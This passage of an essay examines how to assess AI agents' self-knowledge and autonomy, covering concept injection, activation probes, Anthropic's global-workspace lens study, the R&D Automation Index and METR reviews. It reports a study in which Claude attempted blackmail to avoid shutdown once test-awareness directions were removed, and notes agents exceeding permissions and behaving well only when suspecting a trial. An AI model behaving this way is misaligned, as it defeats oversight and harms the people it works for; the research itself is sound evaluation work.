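Concept injection provides the best evidence here that a report can come from a system's own state, because the researcher controls that state. Lindsey's stricter definition of introspection requires that the report be accurate and depend on the state it describes, and that this dependence be internal rather than run through the model's earlier output. The model must also represent that it is in that state, for example by representing "a thought about love" and not just being inclined to write "love". Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last requirement.

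These experiments would not be enough to show that a coding agent has reached Presgraves's level 3, which requires a system to model "its current state and contextual capabilities" accurately. Opus's detection of an injected word concerns its current state. But an agent could detect every injected concept and still be wrong about things its user wants to know, such as whether it can run the tests, has permission to merge or is likely to break the payments code.

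A system that can detect one internal state may not be able to detect others. Lindsey found that different layers worked best for different tasks, and he thinks the simplest explanation of his results is a collection of narrow mechanisms rather than a single one that serves every task. Even within one task, success varied with the concept, and Opus did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". A level covers a class of states, so the developer would need to test a sample of that class, including states the model is likely to miss.

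The deployed agent's instructions, tools and further training could also change the result, as the jump from 11% to 64% in Gemma illustrates. After an update, an agent that previously detected injected concepts may no longer do so, or may give false alarms.

Self-reports can still be useful if a company calibrates them first. It would ask about states it can check, count the hits and false alarms, and then give some weight to the agent's answers about similar states it can't check. This could work for a question such as "Do you have permission to merge?", although looking up the setting is easier. It is harder to calibrate the agent's answer about whether it waits only when it suspects a trial. The company would need cases in which it already knew whether the agent suspected a trial, and to find that out without relying on the agent's word, it would have to examine the model's internal activity.

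## Inspection of a model's internal activity

Anyone who has the weights of a coding agent's model can record the model's activations when the agent decides whether to merge. The activations for each token are thousands of unlabelled numbers. An engineer who suspects that they include a self-model first has to find a pattern that carries information about the agent, usually by training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. The engineer then has to show that the agent uses this pattern, through an *intervention* that changes the activations while the model is running to see how its behaviour changes.

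### Looking for "I am likely to fail"

Suppose the company wants to know whether its coding agent has an internal estimate of its own chance of failing a job. An engineer could take four steps, each of which supports a different part of the claim:

1. *Train a probe.* The engineer gives the agent several hundred jobs, records its activations when it has read each job but written nothing, and notes whether its code later passes the tests. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until jobs that end in failure tend to get higher totals than the others. If the probe also works on new jobs, the agent holds information related to failure.
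2. *Rule out simpler explanations.* The probe may only be picking up how long or how difficult a job is. If it still separates failures from successes among equally long and difficult jobs, the information more probably comes from the agent's own state.
3. *Change the activations.* The probe's weights define a direction, meaning a combination of activations to raise or lower together. The engineer pushes the activations in that direction during an easy job. If the agent now calls for help, and an equally large push in a random direction has no such effect, the information changes behaviour.
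4. *Change the agent.* The engineer takes away the agent's ability to run tests and applies the old probe to the same jobs. If the scores rise along with the failure rate, the agent has revised the information.

The remaining component claim, that the information is correct, is easy to misjudge because the probe learned from the test results. It can therefore predict the agent's failures even if the agent's own information about them is wrong or missing. Suppose the agent is bad at the programming language Rust and has no information that it is. Its activations still differ between Rust jobs and Python jobs, because it has to write in the right language. The probe will learn that the Rust pattern precedes failure and will predict many failures correctly, even though the agent has no information that Rust jobs tend to fail. Pushing the activations towards the Rust pattern might make the agent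 write Rust, but it wouldn't make it ask for help.

Probes of this kind work fairly well. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained them on openly available models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other kinds of factual question better than the models' stated confidence did. The probe's score was strongly correlated with whether a model answered "I don't know", which suggests that the model's behaviour depends on the same information, though a correlation can't prove it. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the method had more trouble with mathematical reasoning. Ashuach and colleagues found a similar divide between facts and mathematics.

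*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a linear probe of a model's hidden states, applied before the model writes any code, predicts whether its first attempt will pass the tests with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gives 0.657. The probe also did far better than Kaddour and colleagues' agents, which were asked for an estimate in words, although the models and tasks were different.

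But controlling for length doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that reuse the same layers several times. Across different questions, activations from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions of whether its answer would be right, once those predictions accounted for difficulty. But the activations did separate right from wrong answers to the *same* question. Difficulty can't explain this, so the activations seem to carry information about how a particular attempt is going, though someone reading the reasoning up to that point might have noticed the same thing.

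Information can also be present in a network without affecting its answers. *Temporal Predictors* describes work by Gekhman and colleagues in which models ranked the correct answer highest internally but systematically failed to give it. No published study appears to have pushed a model's internal activity along a "likely to fail" direction to see whether it asks for help, so it isn't known whether agents act on this information. The most thorough interventions so far concern the more general matter of which words a model is ready to say.

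### A shared workspace in Claude

According to global workspace theory, most brain processes run in parallel and outside awareness, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something with the same function in Claude models. They took no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

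Their instrument, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, needs no labelled examples. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix, J. Multiplying a list of activations, h, by J estimates the final-layer activity that h tends to lead to. The model's own output table, W, converts this into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

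reading = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The tokens at the top of the list are those that h makes the model more likely to output at some point. The averaging matters because in a single prompt, activity may favour a word only because it comes next.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word isn't in the prompt or the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model answered 6. Across 50 similar questions, swapping the unstated concept produced the matching answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the "ant" direction might simply include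 part of the "6" direction. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers did, so the model seems to work out the number from the animal.

Relying on probes alone is risky because most of what a probe detects may have little effect on the model's answer by itself. In one experiment, researchers built an ordinary probe for the unspoken concept in each of 90 questions and split its direction into two parts. The part made of J-lens directions accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-lens directions. An engineer who found "I am likely to fail" with a probe might therefore be detecting activity that has little effect on the model's output.

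Even information in the workspace affects only some behaviour. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. So an inspection needs to show which behaviour the information changes. For example, a coding agent's estimate of its chance of failure might determine what it tells a user who asks, but not whether it starts the job.

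Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token had a similarly selective effect. In the heaviest version, the model's accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero, while its scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed.

### Suspecting a test, and other signs of a self-model

The company wanted to know whether its agent waits for approval only when it suspects a trial. Gurnee and colleagues answered a similar question about blackmail. In their scenario, Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to company email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, including "simulation", "mock" and "testing".

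The removal reduced the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%, and raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The suspicion of being tested was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour, but apparently not the main one, because it still refrained in 167 runs. The 180 runs came from only six prompts, and removing a word like "fictional" may change more than the model's suspicion. Even so, an engineer could do the same to the coding agent and see whether it still waits for approval, without relying on what the agent says about itself.

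Some readings look more like parts of a self-model. When Sonnet 4.5 was about to reply as a fictional character, the lens often listed "fictional" and "disclaimer", but not when the model was replying as Claude. In another experiment, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer so that it chose an option the model had earlier rejected. "BUT" then appeared prominently in the lens, yet the model still argued for the option in 88% of cases. If "BUT" reflects the model's preference, the model had information about its own preference and argued against that preference.

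Gurnee and colleagues also told the model not to think about something while it copied out a sentence. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in the lens in 93% of trials, compared with 17% for the same model before its training as an assistant. They tentatively interpret this as a trace of the model monitoring its own thinking, but concede that the words might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure to obey it.

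The lens also gives a list of words without grammar, which is a serious limitation when looking for self-models. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. A coding agent that reads a bug report will probably have "fail" in its workspace, but the word could refer to the program, the test or the agent. To find a self-model, an engineer would have to show that the agent applies the word to itself.

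Gurnee and colleagues list other limits. The lens can detect only concepts that have a single token, and some of its readings make no sense. It finds almost nothing in roughly the first third of the network, and they don't know whether the lens is at fault. They also can't predict which tasks will depend on the workspace. A well-practised bad habit might bypass the workspace altogether, so a reading that shows nothing suspicious in the coding agent would be weak evidence that the agent isn't about to merge without permission.

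### Thousands of explanations for one network

A successful intervention supports an explanation of a network, but other explanations may fit just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could check nearly every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, the parity problem for two-digit strings, where the output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

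A network can compute XOR in many ways. It could work out whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and output 1 if the answers are yes and no. Or it could check whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, and output 1 if either is true. Both methods give the same outputs, but the network would hold different information in its intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations. In the second, they started with an algorithm and searched for neurons that match its steps even under intervention. They tested only two of the 56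 XOR algorithms on their list and found 159 perfect matches, including some for both.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

Some differences between these explanations would not matter to a rater. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a rater who wants to know whether a coding agent estimates its own chances doesn't care which neurons it uses. The more serious finding is that two different algorithms passed every test. "Call an engineer if I am likely to fail" and "call an engineer if the job is hard" might fit the coding agent equally well.

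Large language models may not have this problem, since their training is so different from that of a six-neuron network. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but think someone should then show why the problem disappears. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

They also discuss a more relaxed response, accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. This would suit a rater if the rival explanations made the same predictions, but the two explanations of the coding agent don't. If the agent gets the same jobs but can no longer run tests, only the explanation in terms of its own chances predicts more calls to the engineer. The rater should look for changes like this one, for which the explanations predict different behaviour.

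### Finding any algorithm in any network

Méloux and colleagues' second search is an instance of a wider method called *causal abstraction*. A network counts as implementing an algorithm if its activations can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that changing one has the same effect as changing the other. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to somebody. The right continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task stores one variable, whether the giver was named first or second, and then answers with the other person.

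To test whether a language model implements the algorithm, a researcher also runs the model on a sentence in which the person named first is the giver. She translates the activations from that run into a value of the variable, copies that value into the run about Kristi, and translates back into activations. With the copied value, the algorithm would output "Kristi". The intervention succeeds if the model does too, and the share of interventions that succeed measures how well the algorithm matches the model.

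Most researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations of the activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly under some translation, so a match is not evidence of which algorithm the network uses. They assume that the possible inputs can be put in a list, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that suitable activations in any layer can produce any output. They also assume that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

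This happens because the translation can perform the whole computation itself. It can identify the input from the activations, calculate the correct value of the algorithm's variable, and, after a change, select whatever activations make the later layers produce the required answer. Its role is like that of the programmers of Block's conversation machine, who worked out the machine's replies in advance.

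The problem also occurs in practice. With flexible translations, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. An engineer with a flexible enough tool could therefore appear to find a self-model in an untrained network.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that such a match counts as implementation in a minimal sense. But it argues that people usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases they haven't tried, which requires restricting the translation. In its example, a child is shown a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and learns to judge whether both pairs match or neither does. A child who has learned the general rule should also be able to apply it to arrows. A translation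 that relies on accidental features of the original examples gives no reason to expect this. Sutter and colleagues' own results support the point, since a translation they fitted on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with other names.

I think this reply is right, but it doesn't determine which restriction to use, and a strict one, such as allowing only linear probes, can miss information that the activations contain. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason at length, a linear probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.64, while a non-linear probe reached 0.76. However, *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear translations and rotations can fit spurious features by exploiting a neuron that plays no causal role in the model.

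Whatever the restriction, it would help the engineer to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, and distrust the method if it finds a self-model there too. It would also help to fit the translation on some kinds of job, such as database work, and test it on others.

### A checklist from theories of consciousness

A better translation wouldn't determine which internal properties a level should require. For consciousness, Butlin, Long and colleagues proposed a way of choosing them in 2023 and revised it in 2025. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they derived 14 *indicators* from five scientific theories of consciousness. Indicators are computational properties that an evaluator can look for in an AI system. The five theories include global workspace theory and two that are about self-representation. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious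 only if the system represents itself as being in it, and attention schema theory holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention.

The 2023 version assumes *computational functionalism*, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) notes that a system's architecture is relevant evidence because of this assumption. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living cells could agree that a system has all 14 indicators and still not be persuaded that it is conscious. The 2025 version argues that the method can be extended to theories that don't share the assumption.

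According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), evaluators are meant to use indicators to adjust how likely they think it is that a system is conscious, not as a threshold test. Counting indicators would be a mistake because they come from rival theories. A system with three indicators from one theory could be a better or worse candidate for consciousness than a system with one indicator from each of three theories, depending on which theory is true. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) reports that in 2023 Butlin and colleagues found no existing system with more than a few indicators, but thought developers could build most of the indicators with the techniques of the time.

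To judge whether an indicator is present, an evaluator has to decide what its wording means for a particular machine. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes the agency indicator as learning from feedback and choosing outputs so as to pursue goals, especially when the system responds flexibly to competing goals. The coding agent's developer used feedback to train the model, but its weights have been fixed since then. During a job, the agent "learns" only in the sense that test results become part of its input and affect its next attempt. Even if three evaluators agreed on every fact about the agent, one might mark the indicator as present because of the training, another might mark it as present because of the test results, and the third might mark it as absent because a system with fixed weights isn't learning.

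Evaluators could similarly disagree about the workspace in Claude. In the version of the theory based on neurons, information enters the workspace by "ignition", a sudden all-or-nothing amplification. Gurnee and colleagues found something like this when they replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations settled sharply on one country or the other. But the brain's workspace broadcasts through loops, whereas the broadcast they found in Claude runs once through the layers. They also found no clearly separate specialist processes competing to enter the workspace. An evaluator could therefore mark the indicator as present only if they define a workspace by what it does, without requiring the brain's architecture.

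Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment, including two of the scientists who developed the neuronal version of the theory, and published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, those two scientists, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), explain that they based their commentary on several rounds of discussion with Lindsey in May and June, while Anthropic's report was still changing, partly in response to their queries. Their commentary is valuable criticism, but it isn't an independent replication of the experiments.

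Even if everyone agreed that Claude has a workspace, that wouldn't show it has a self-model. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest J-lens directions, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became detached and mechanical. So did its descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The workspace seems to support descriptions of experience in general, not only Claude's own.

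### Who can look inside

Probes, lenses and interventions need *white-box access* (access to a model's weights and internal activity), which outsiders seldom have for the leading commercial models. The experiments on Claude come from its own developer. Other researchers can try the J-lens on open models. The website Neuronpedia provides readings for these, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one. Such work is a good check on the method, but it can't confirm that Sonnet 4.5 would attempt blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Similarly, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results for open models don't show that a closed model holds the same information about its chances of success.

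If the software company rents the model behind its coding agent, it can't inspect the model's internal activity either. It can read its own scaffold, but it can only send text to the model and receive text back. To find out whether the agent waits for approval only when it suspects a trial, the company would have to ask the model's developer to remove the test-related directions and repeat the trials. The developer would also need the company's instructions and tools, because a result for the model alone might not apply to the agent. The company would then have to trust the developer's report on a model the developer sells.

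## Records of AI systems at work

The software company can't look inside the model it rents, but it can record everything its coding agent does on the company's computers. Software writes part of this record automatically, including the time of every command and the name of the engineer who approved each merge. People and agents write the rest. If the agent posts that it has fixed a bug, that message is another self-report, and the bug may still be there.

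Records cover ordinary work, including situations that no tester would have thought of, but nobody has controlled the conditions. A tester can give two agents the same job, whereas in the records one agent may have had easier jobs, more patient users or different settings. A rater then has to work out how much of any difference between them comes from the agents themselves.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

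In September 2026, Anthropic used its own work records to assign levels to its research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measurement is a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which takes its levels from the research organisation Epoch AI.

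Epoch AI published the levels in June 2026, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. The title refers to a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs, which economists use to track automation. Its descriptions are too broad for AI research (one task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software"), so Epoch's researchers listed more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run for faults. They then rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. Anthropic calls these ratings AL0 to AL5:

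| Level | Epoch's label | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then, for example with looking things up, without changing how people work |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a human drives most of it and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, while a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
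| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new mix of training data makes a model better at arithmetic. At AL3, she designs the comparison, has Claude write and run the code, decides which results matter and puts the findings together. At AL4, she asks Claude to find out whether the new mix helps, and Claude designs the comparison, runs it and writes it up. She steps in if something goes wrong and approves the result.

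According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. The 90% includes the 26% that Claude led, so at least 64% was at AL3. Readers can easily miss this overlap in news reports such as Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, which says that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also" collaborates on about 90%.

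Another Anthropic count is much higher. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. The two figures are compatible, because Claude can write every line of a program while a researcher decides what it should do. Someone who measured autonomy by the share of code would rate much of Anthropic's AL3 work too high.

The finding that nothing was at AL5 depends on how strictly the level is read. Epoch's wording allows a little human involvement and applies to one task at a time. As Mint describes Anthropic's use of AL5, the AI would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without a human. An agent that restarts failed training runs every night, while an engineer glances at a summary once a week, could be at AL5 under Epoch's wording but below it under the stricter reading.

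Any percentage of work also depends on how one divides the work into tasks. Suppose a project consists of one decision about what to study, which a human makes with some help from Claude, and three pieces of programming that Claude leads. Then 75% of the project is at AL4 if each piece of programming counts as a task, but only 50% if all the programming counts as one. Epoch's researchers faced the same kind of choice for their list, and split a task when they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times.

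All six levels describe a division of work, so none requires the AI to have a self-model or any other particular internal structure. The software company could move its coding agent from AL4 towards AL5 just by switching off the approval step. Claude's rise from under 1% to 26% could similarly come from better models, better tools or researchers delegating more, and probably comes from all three.

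### Claude as the rater

Anthropic got these figures by examining internal records, including Slack messages and documents, and using its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

Claude may rate Claude's work too highly. Suppose it wrongly gives AL4 to a fixed share of lower-level work. That share can't be much above 1%, because less than 1% of February's work was rated AL4. If the share was the same in August, at least 25% of August's work really was at AL4, so a constant error rate can't explain the rise.

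A rating error that grew between February and August could shift the results. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and agents tend to write a lot about their work. A researcher who designs an experiment on a walk may leave no record of it, while the agent that runs the experiment posts a long summary. A rater who sees only the summary might conclude that the agent led the work. As agents write more of the records, this mistake would become more common even if people contributed as much as before. Using a different version of Claude to rate each month could also shift the results.

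Earlier work suggests that Claude may err in the opposite direction. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude judged whether a human was involved in individual agent actions, and the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. If it did the same with research records, it would rate some work too low. This is only weak evidence, because the two kinds of judgement differ.

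People could settle much of this by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings. The sample would have to be fairly large. If Claude matched the human raters on 30 of 34 tasks, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 73% to 95%. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, had only 34 known answers for checking a model's estimates of how long people would have needed to do their work without Claude Code. The transcripts came from seven METR staff in a single month and left out work they did without AI, so the result probably overstates how much time AI saved them overall.

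Automatic logs provide another check on simple facts. Anthropic had a model read transcripts of Claude Code sessions and classify the purpose of each one. In more than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or changing code, the log confirmed that code had changed. This is good evidence that the model can tell programming from other work. But the log doesn't record who had the idea for the change, which is what separates AL3 from AL4.

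The people who did the work could help here, since a researcher usually knows whether she designed an experiment or only approved one. She would still have to interpret the rubric. If she rejected Claude's first two designs and accepted the third, she might call this supervision (AL4), while a colleague might call it close direction (AL3). Validation by people therefore needs several raters per task and a measure of how often they agree.

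### What a survey of staff can support

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. In May, METR published a review of that part of the report and concluded that the evidence given did not adequately support the argument.

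METR thought that the survey results gave little information about the overall level of risk, and objected to the sample size, the framing of the survey and the coarseness of the questions. Sample size matters even when everyone agrees. If a company asks 15 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher and all 15 say no, up to about 18% of all staff could still think it could, at the usual 95% confidence level. METR also found that Anthropic's report had mistakenly counted one missing response as a negative one.

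If a survey asks only whether a model can replace a junior researcher, an employee who thinks it can do a tenth of the job and one who thinks it can do nine-tenths would both say no. METR recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. Epoch's levels would help with the answer options, because the two employees would probably choose different levels.

METR's remaining objection, which would apply even to a large and detailed survey, was that calibrated answers to questions like these are hard to get, as its earlier research had shown. Employees have to imagine how the work would have gone without AI, or with a model that had better tools, and they rarely find out whether they were right.

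The newest example is METR's investigation of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models only about 2 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

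Both figures could be roughly right. If half of a project speeds up twelvefold and the other half, spent on things like waiting for a training run, takes as long as before, the project takes 1/2 + 1/24, or about 54%, of its former time, making it about 1.85 times as fast. Even if every employee answered accurately, a rater who used the poll to measure how far AI had automated the company's research would be badly misled.

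METR also criticised the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's November investigation found that Anthropic's research was advancing mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, which fits the absence of AL5 in the index. Yet most of the acceleration seemed to come from AI. A company can therefore truthfully report that none of its work is at the top level while AI is already changing how fast it works.

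In May, METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that neither the report nor the review applies to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

### How users and settings shape autonomy

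Anthropic's usage study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, draws on records of its customers' activity from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions. They also studied 998,481 actions that thousands of customers' agents took through Anthropic's public interface for developers, but they could analyse each of these actions only by itself.

One measure is how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. This threshold rose smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, so the researchers doubt that better models were the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent with bigger jobs, and the product was improving. The figure fell somewhat after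 mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

The length of an agent's turn is an awkward measure of autonomy because it also depends on speed. Anthropic offers a mode in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes 2.5 times as fast. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of writing, this mode would cut it to 18 minutes, but the agent would do the same work just as independently.

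The approval records are easier to interpret. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch on automatic approval. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience used it in more than 40%. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a user who approves each step is at most an approver (L4), while one who automatically approves every action and watches is closer to an observer (L5). The same product can therefore be at different levels for different users, and a company could lower the average level just by making automatic approval harder to find.

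The researchers interpret the rise as a gradual build-up of trust, though they add that some users may be changing the default to suit themselves. The rise may also partly reflect which users stay. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Following the same users over time would show how many changed their habits.

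People who use automatic approval may still be supervising. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. New users approve each step beforehand, so they have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. The arrangement with fewer approvals may therefore leave the user with as much control, which is Shneiderman's point. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder jobs, and neither rate measures whether users interrupted at the right moments.

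Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people and found that people made most of the planning decisions while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A single level describes this pattern poorly. On Epoch's scale, a session in which the user plans and Claude does the rest could be AL3, because a human makes the important decisions, or AL4, because Claude completes most of the task from a general request.

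The researchers had Claude rate the autonomy of actions taken through the developer interface on a scale from 1 to 10. Some of the highest averages were for routine tasks, such as automated checks on the health of a computer system (8.0) and sending meeting reminders (7.6). These scores make sense if autonomy means acting without being told at each step, but Presgraves would give a scheduled reminder an idle level of only 2. The researchers recommend using the scores to compare actions, not as absolute measurements.

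Records from the developer interface also leave out much of the surrounding system. About 73% of actions appeared to involve a human, and the researchers treat their estimates of human involvement as upper limits because Claude tended to identify people who weren't there. But a customer's employee might also review an agent's output later in software that Anthropic can't observe, which would make the true share higher. The researchers also couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades went through, and they think many of the riskiest-looking actions were tests rather than real work.

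The researchers conclude that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises. They also think models could handle more autonomy than users currently give them. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session, across all tasks, fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An agent may therefore appear at a low level in the records because its user is cautious, even if it is capable of more.

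An agent can also exceed what its user or developer has allowed, so a list of permissions doesn't establish how much autonomy it exercises. In 2026, several AI companies reported that agents had done this in tests. Mint reports that Anthropic's automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by the company's internal agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. This number depends on the monitor as well as the agents, because a stricter monitor would block more and the count leaves out any forbidden actions that the existing monitor missed.

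### When an agent stops by itself

Mirsky's L3 concerns when an agent hands control back to a human, so it is one of the few levels for which records of ordinary work could provide evidence about self-knowledge. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The researchers suggest that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warn that it may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the result.

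Claude sorted 500,000 turns by why the agent had stopped. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by the need to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%). None of these requires the agent to judge that a job is beyond its ability. An agent that lacks a password will get stuck whether or not it has a self-model. Some stops to offer a choice may reflect the agent's doubts about its own ability, but the category doesn't show how many.

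Even a perfect list of reasons wouldn't show whether the agent stops when it should. Once it stops, the user usually helps, so nobody learns whether it would have failed alone. The software company could test this by copying a random sample of these jobs into an isolated environment and telling the agent to continue without help. If it failed these jobs much more often than similar ones on which it hadn't stopped, its stops would help predict failure.

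*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, draws on far fewer observations and assigns its agents a definite level. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents running on live systems. Each agent was built on a language model and had a lasting memory, an email account, access to a chat service, its own files, and the ability to run commands on its computer. Some of the researchers' requests were ordinary, and others were meant to make the agents fail.

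These agents would rank high on a scale of permission and would get Cihon and colleagues' top rating for actions, but Shapira and colleagues put them at Mirsky's L2, along with robot vacuums. Shapira and colleagues' version of L3 requires an agent to hand over to its owner when a situation is beyond its competence. The agents did not do this reliably, although they could send an email or run a command unaided. Giving them more powers would not have raised their level, and would have made each failure to hand over more harmful.

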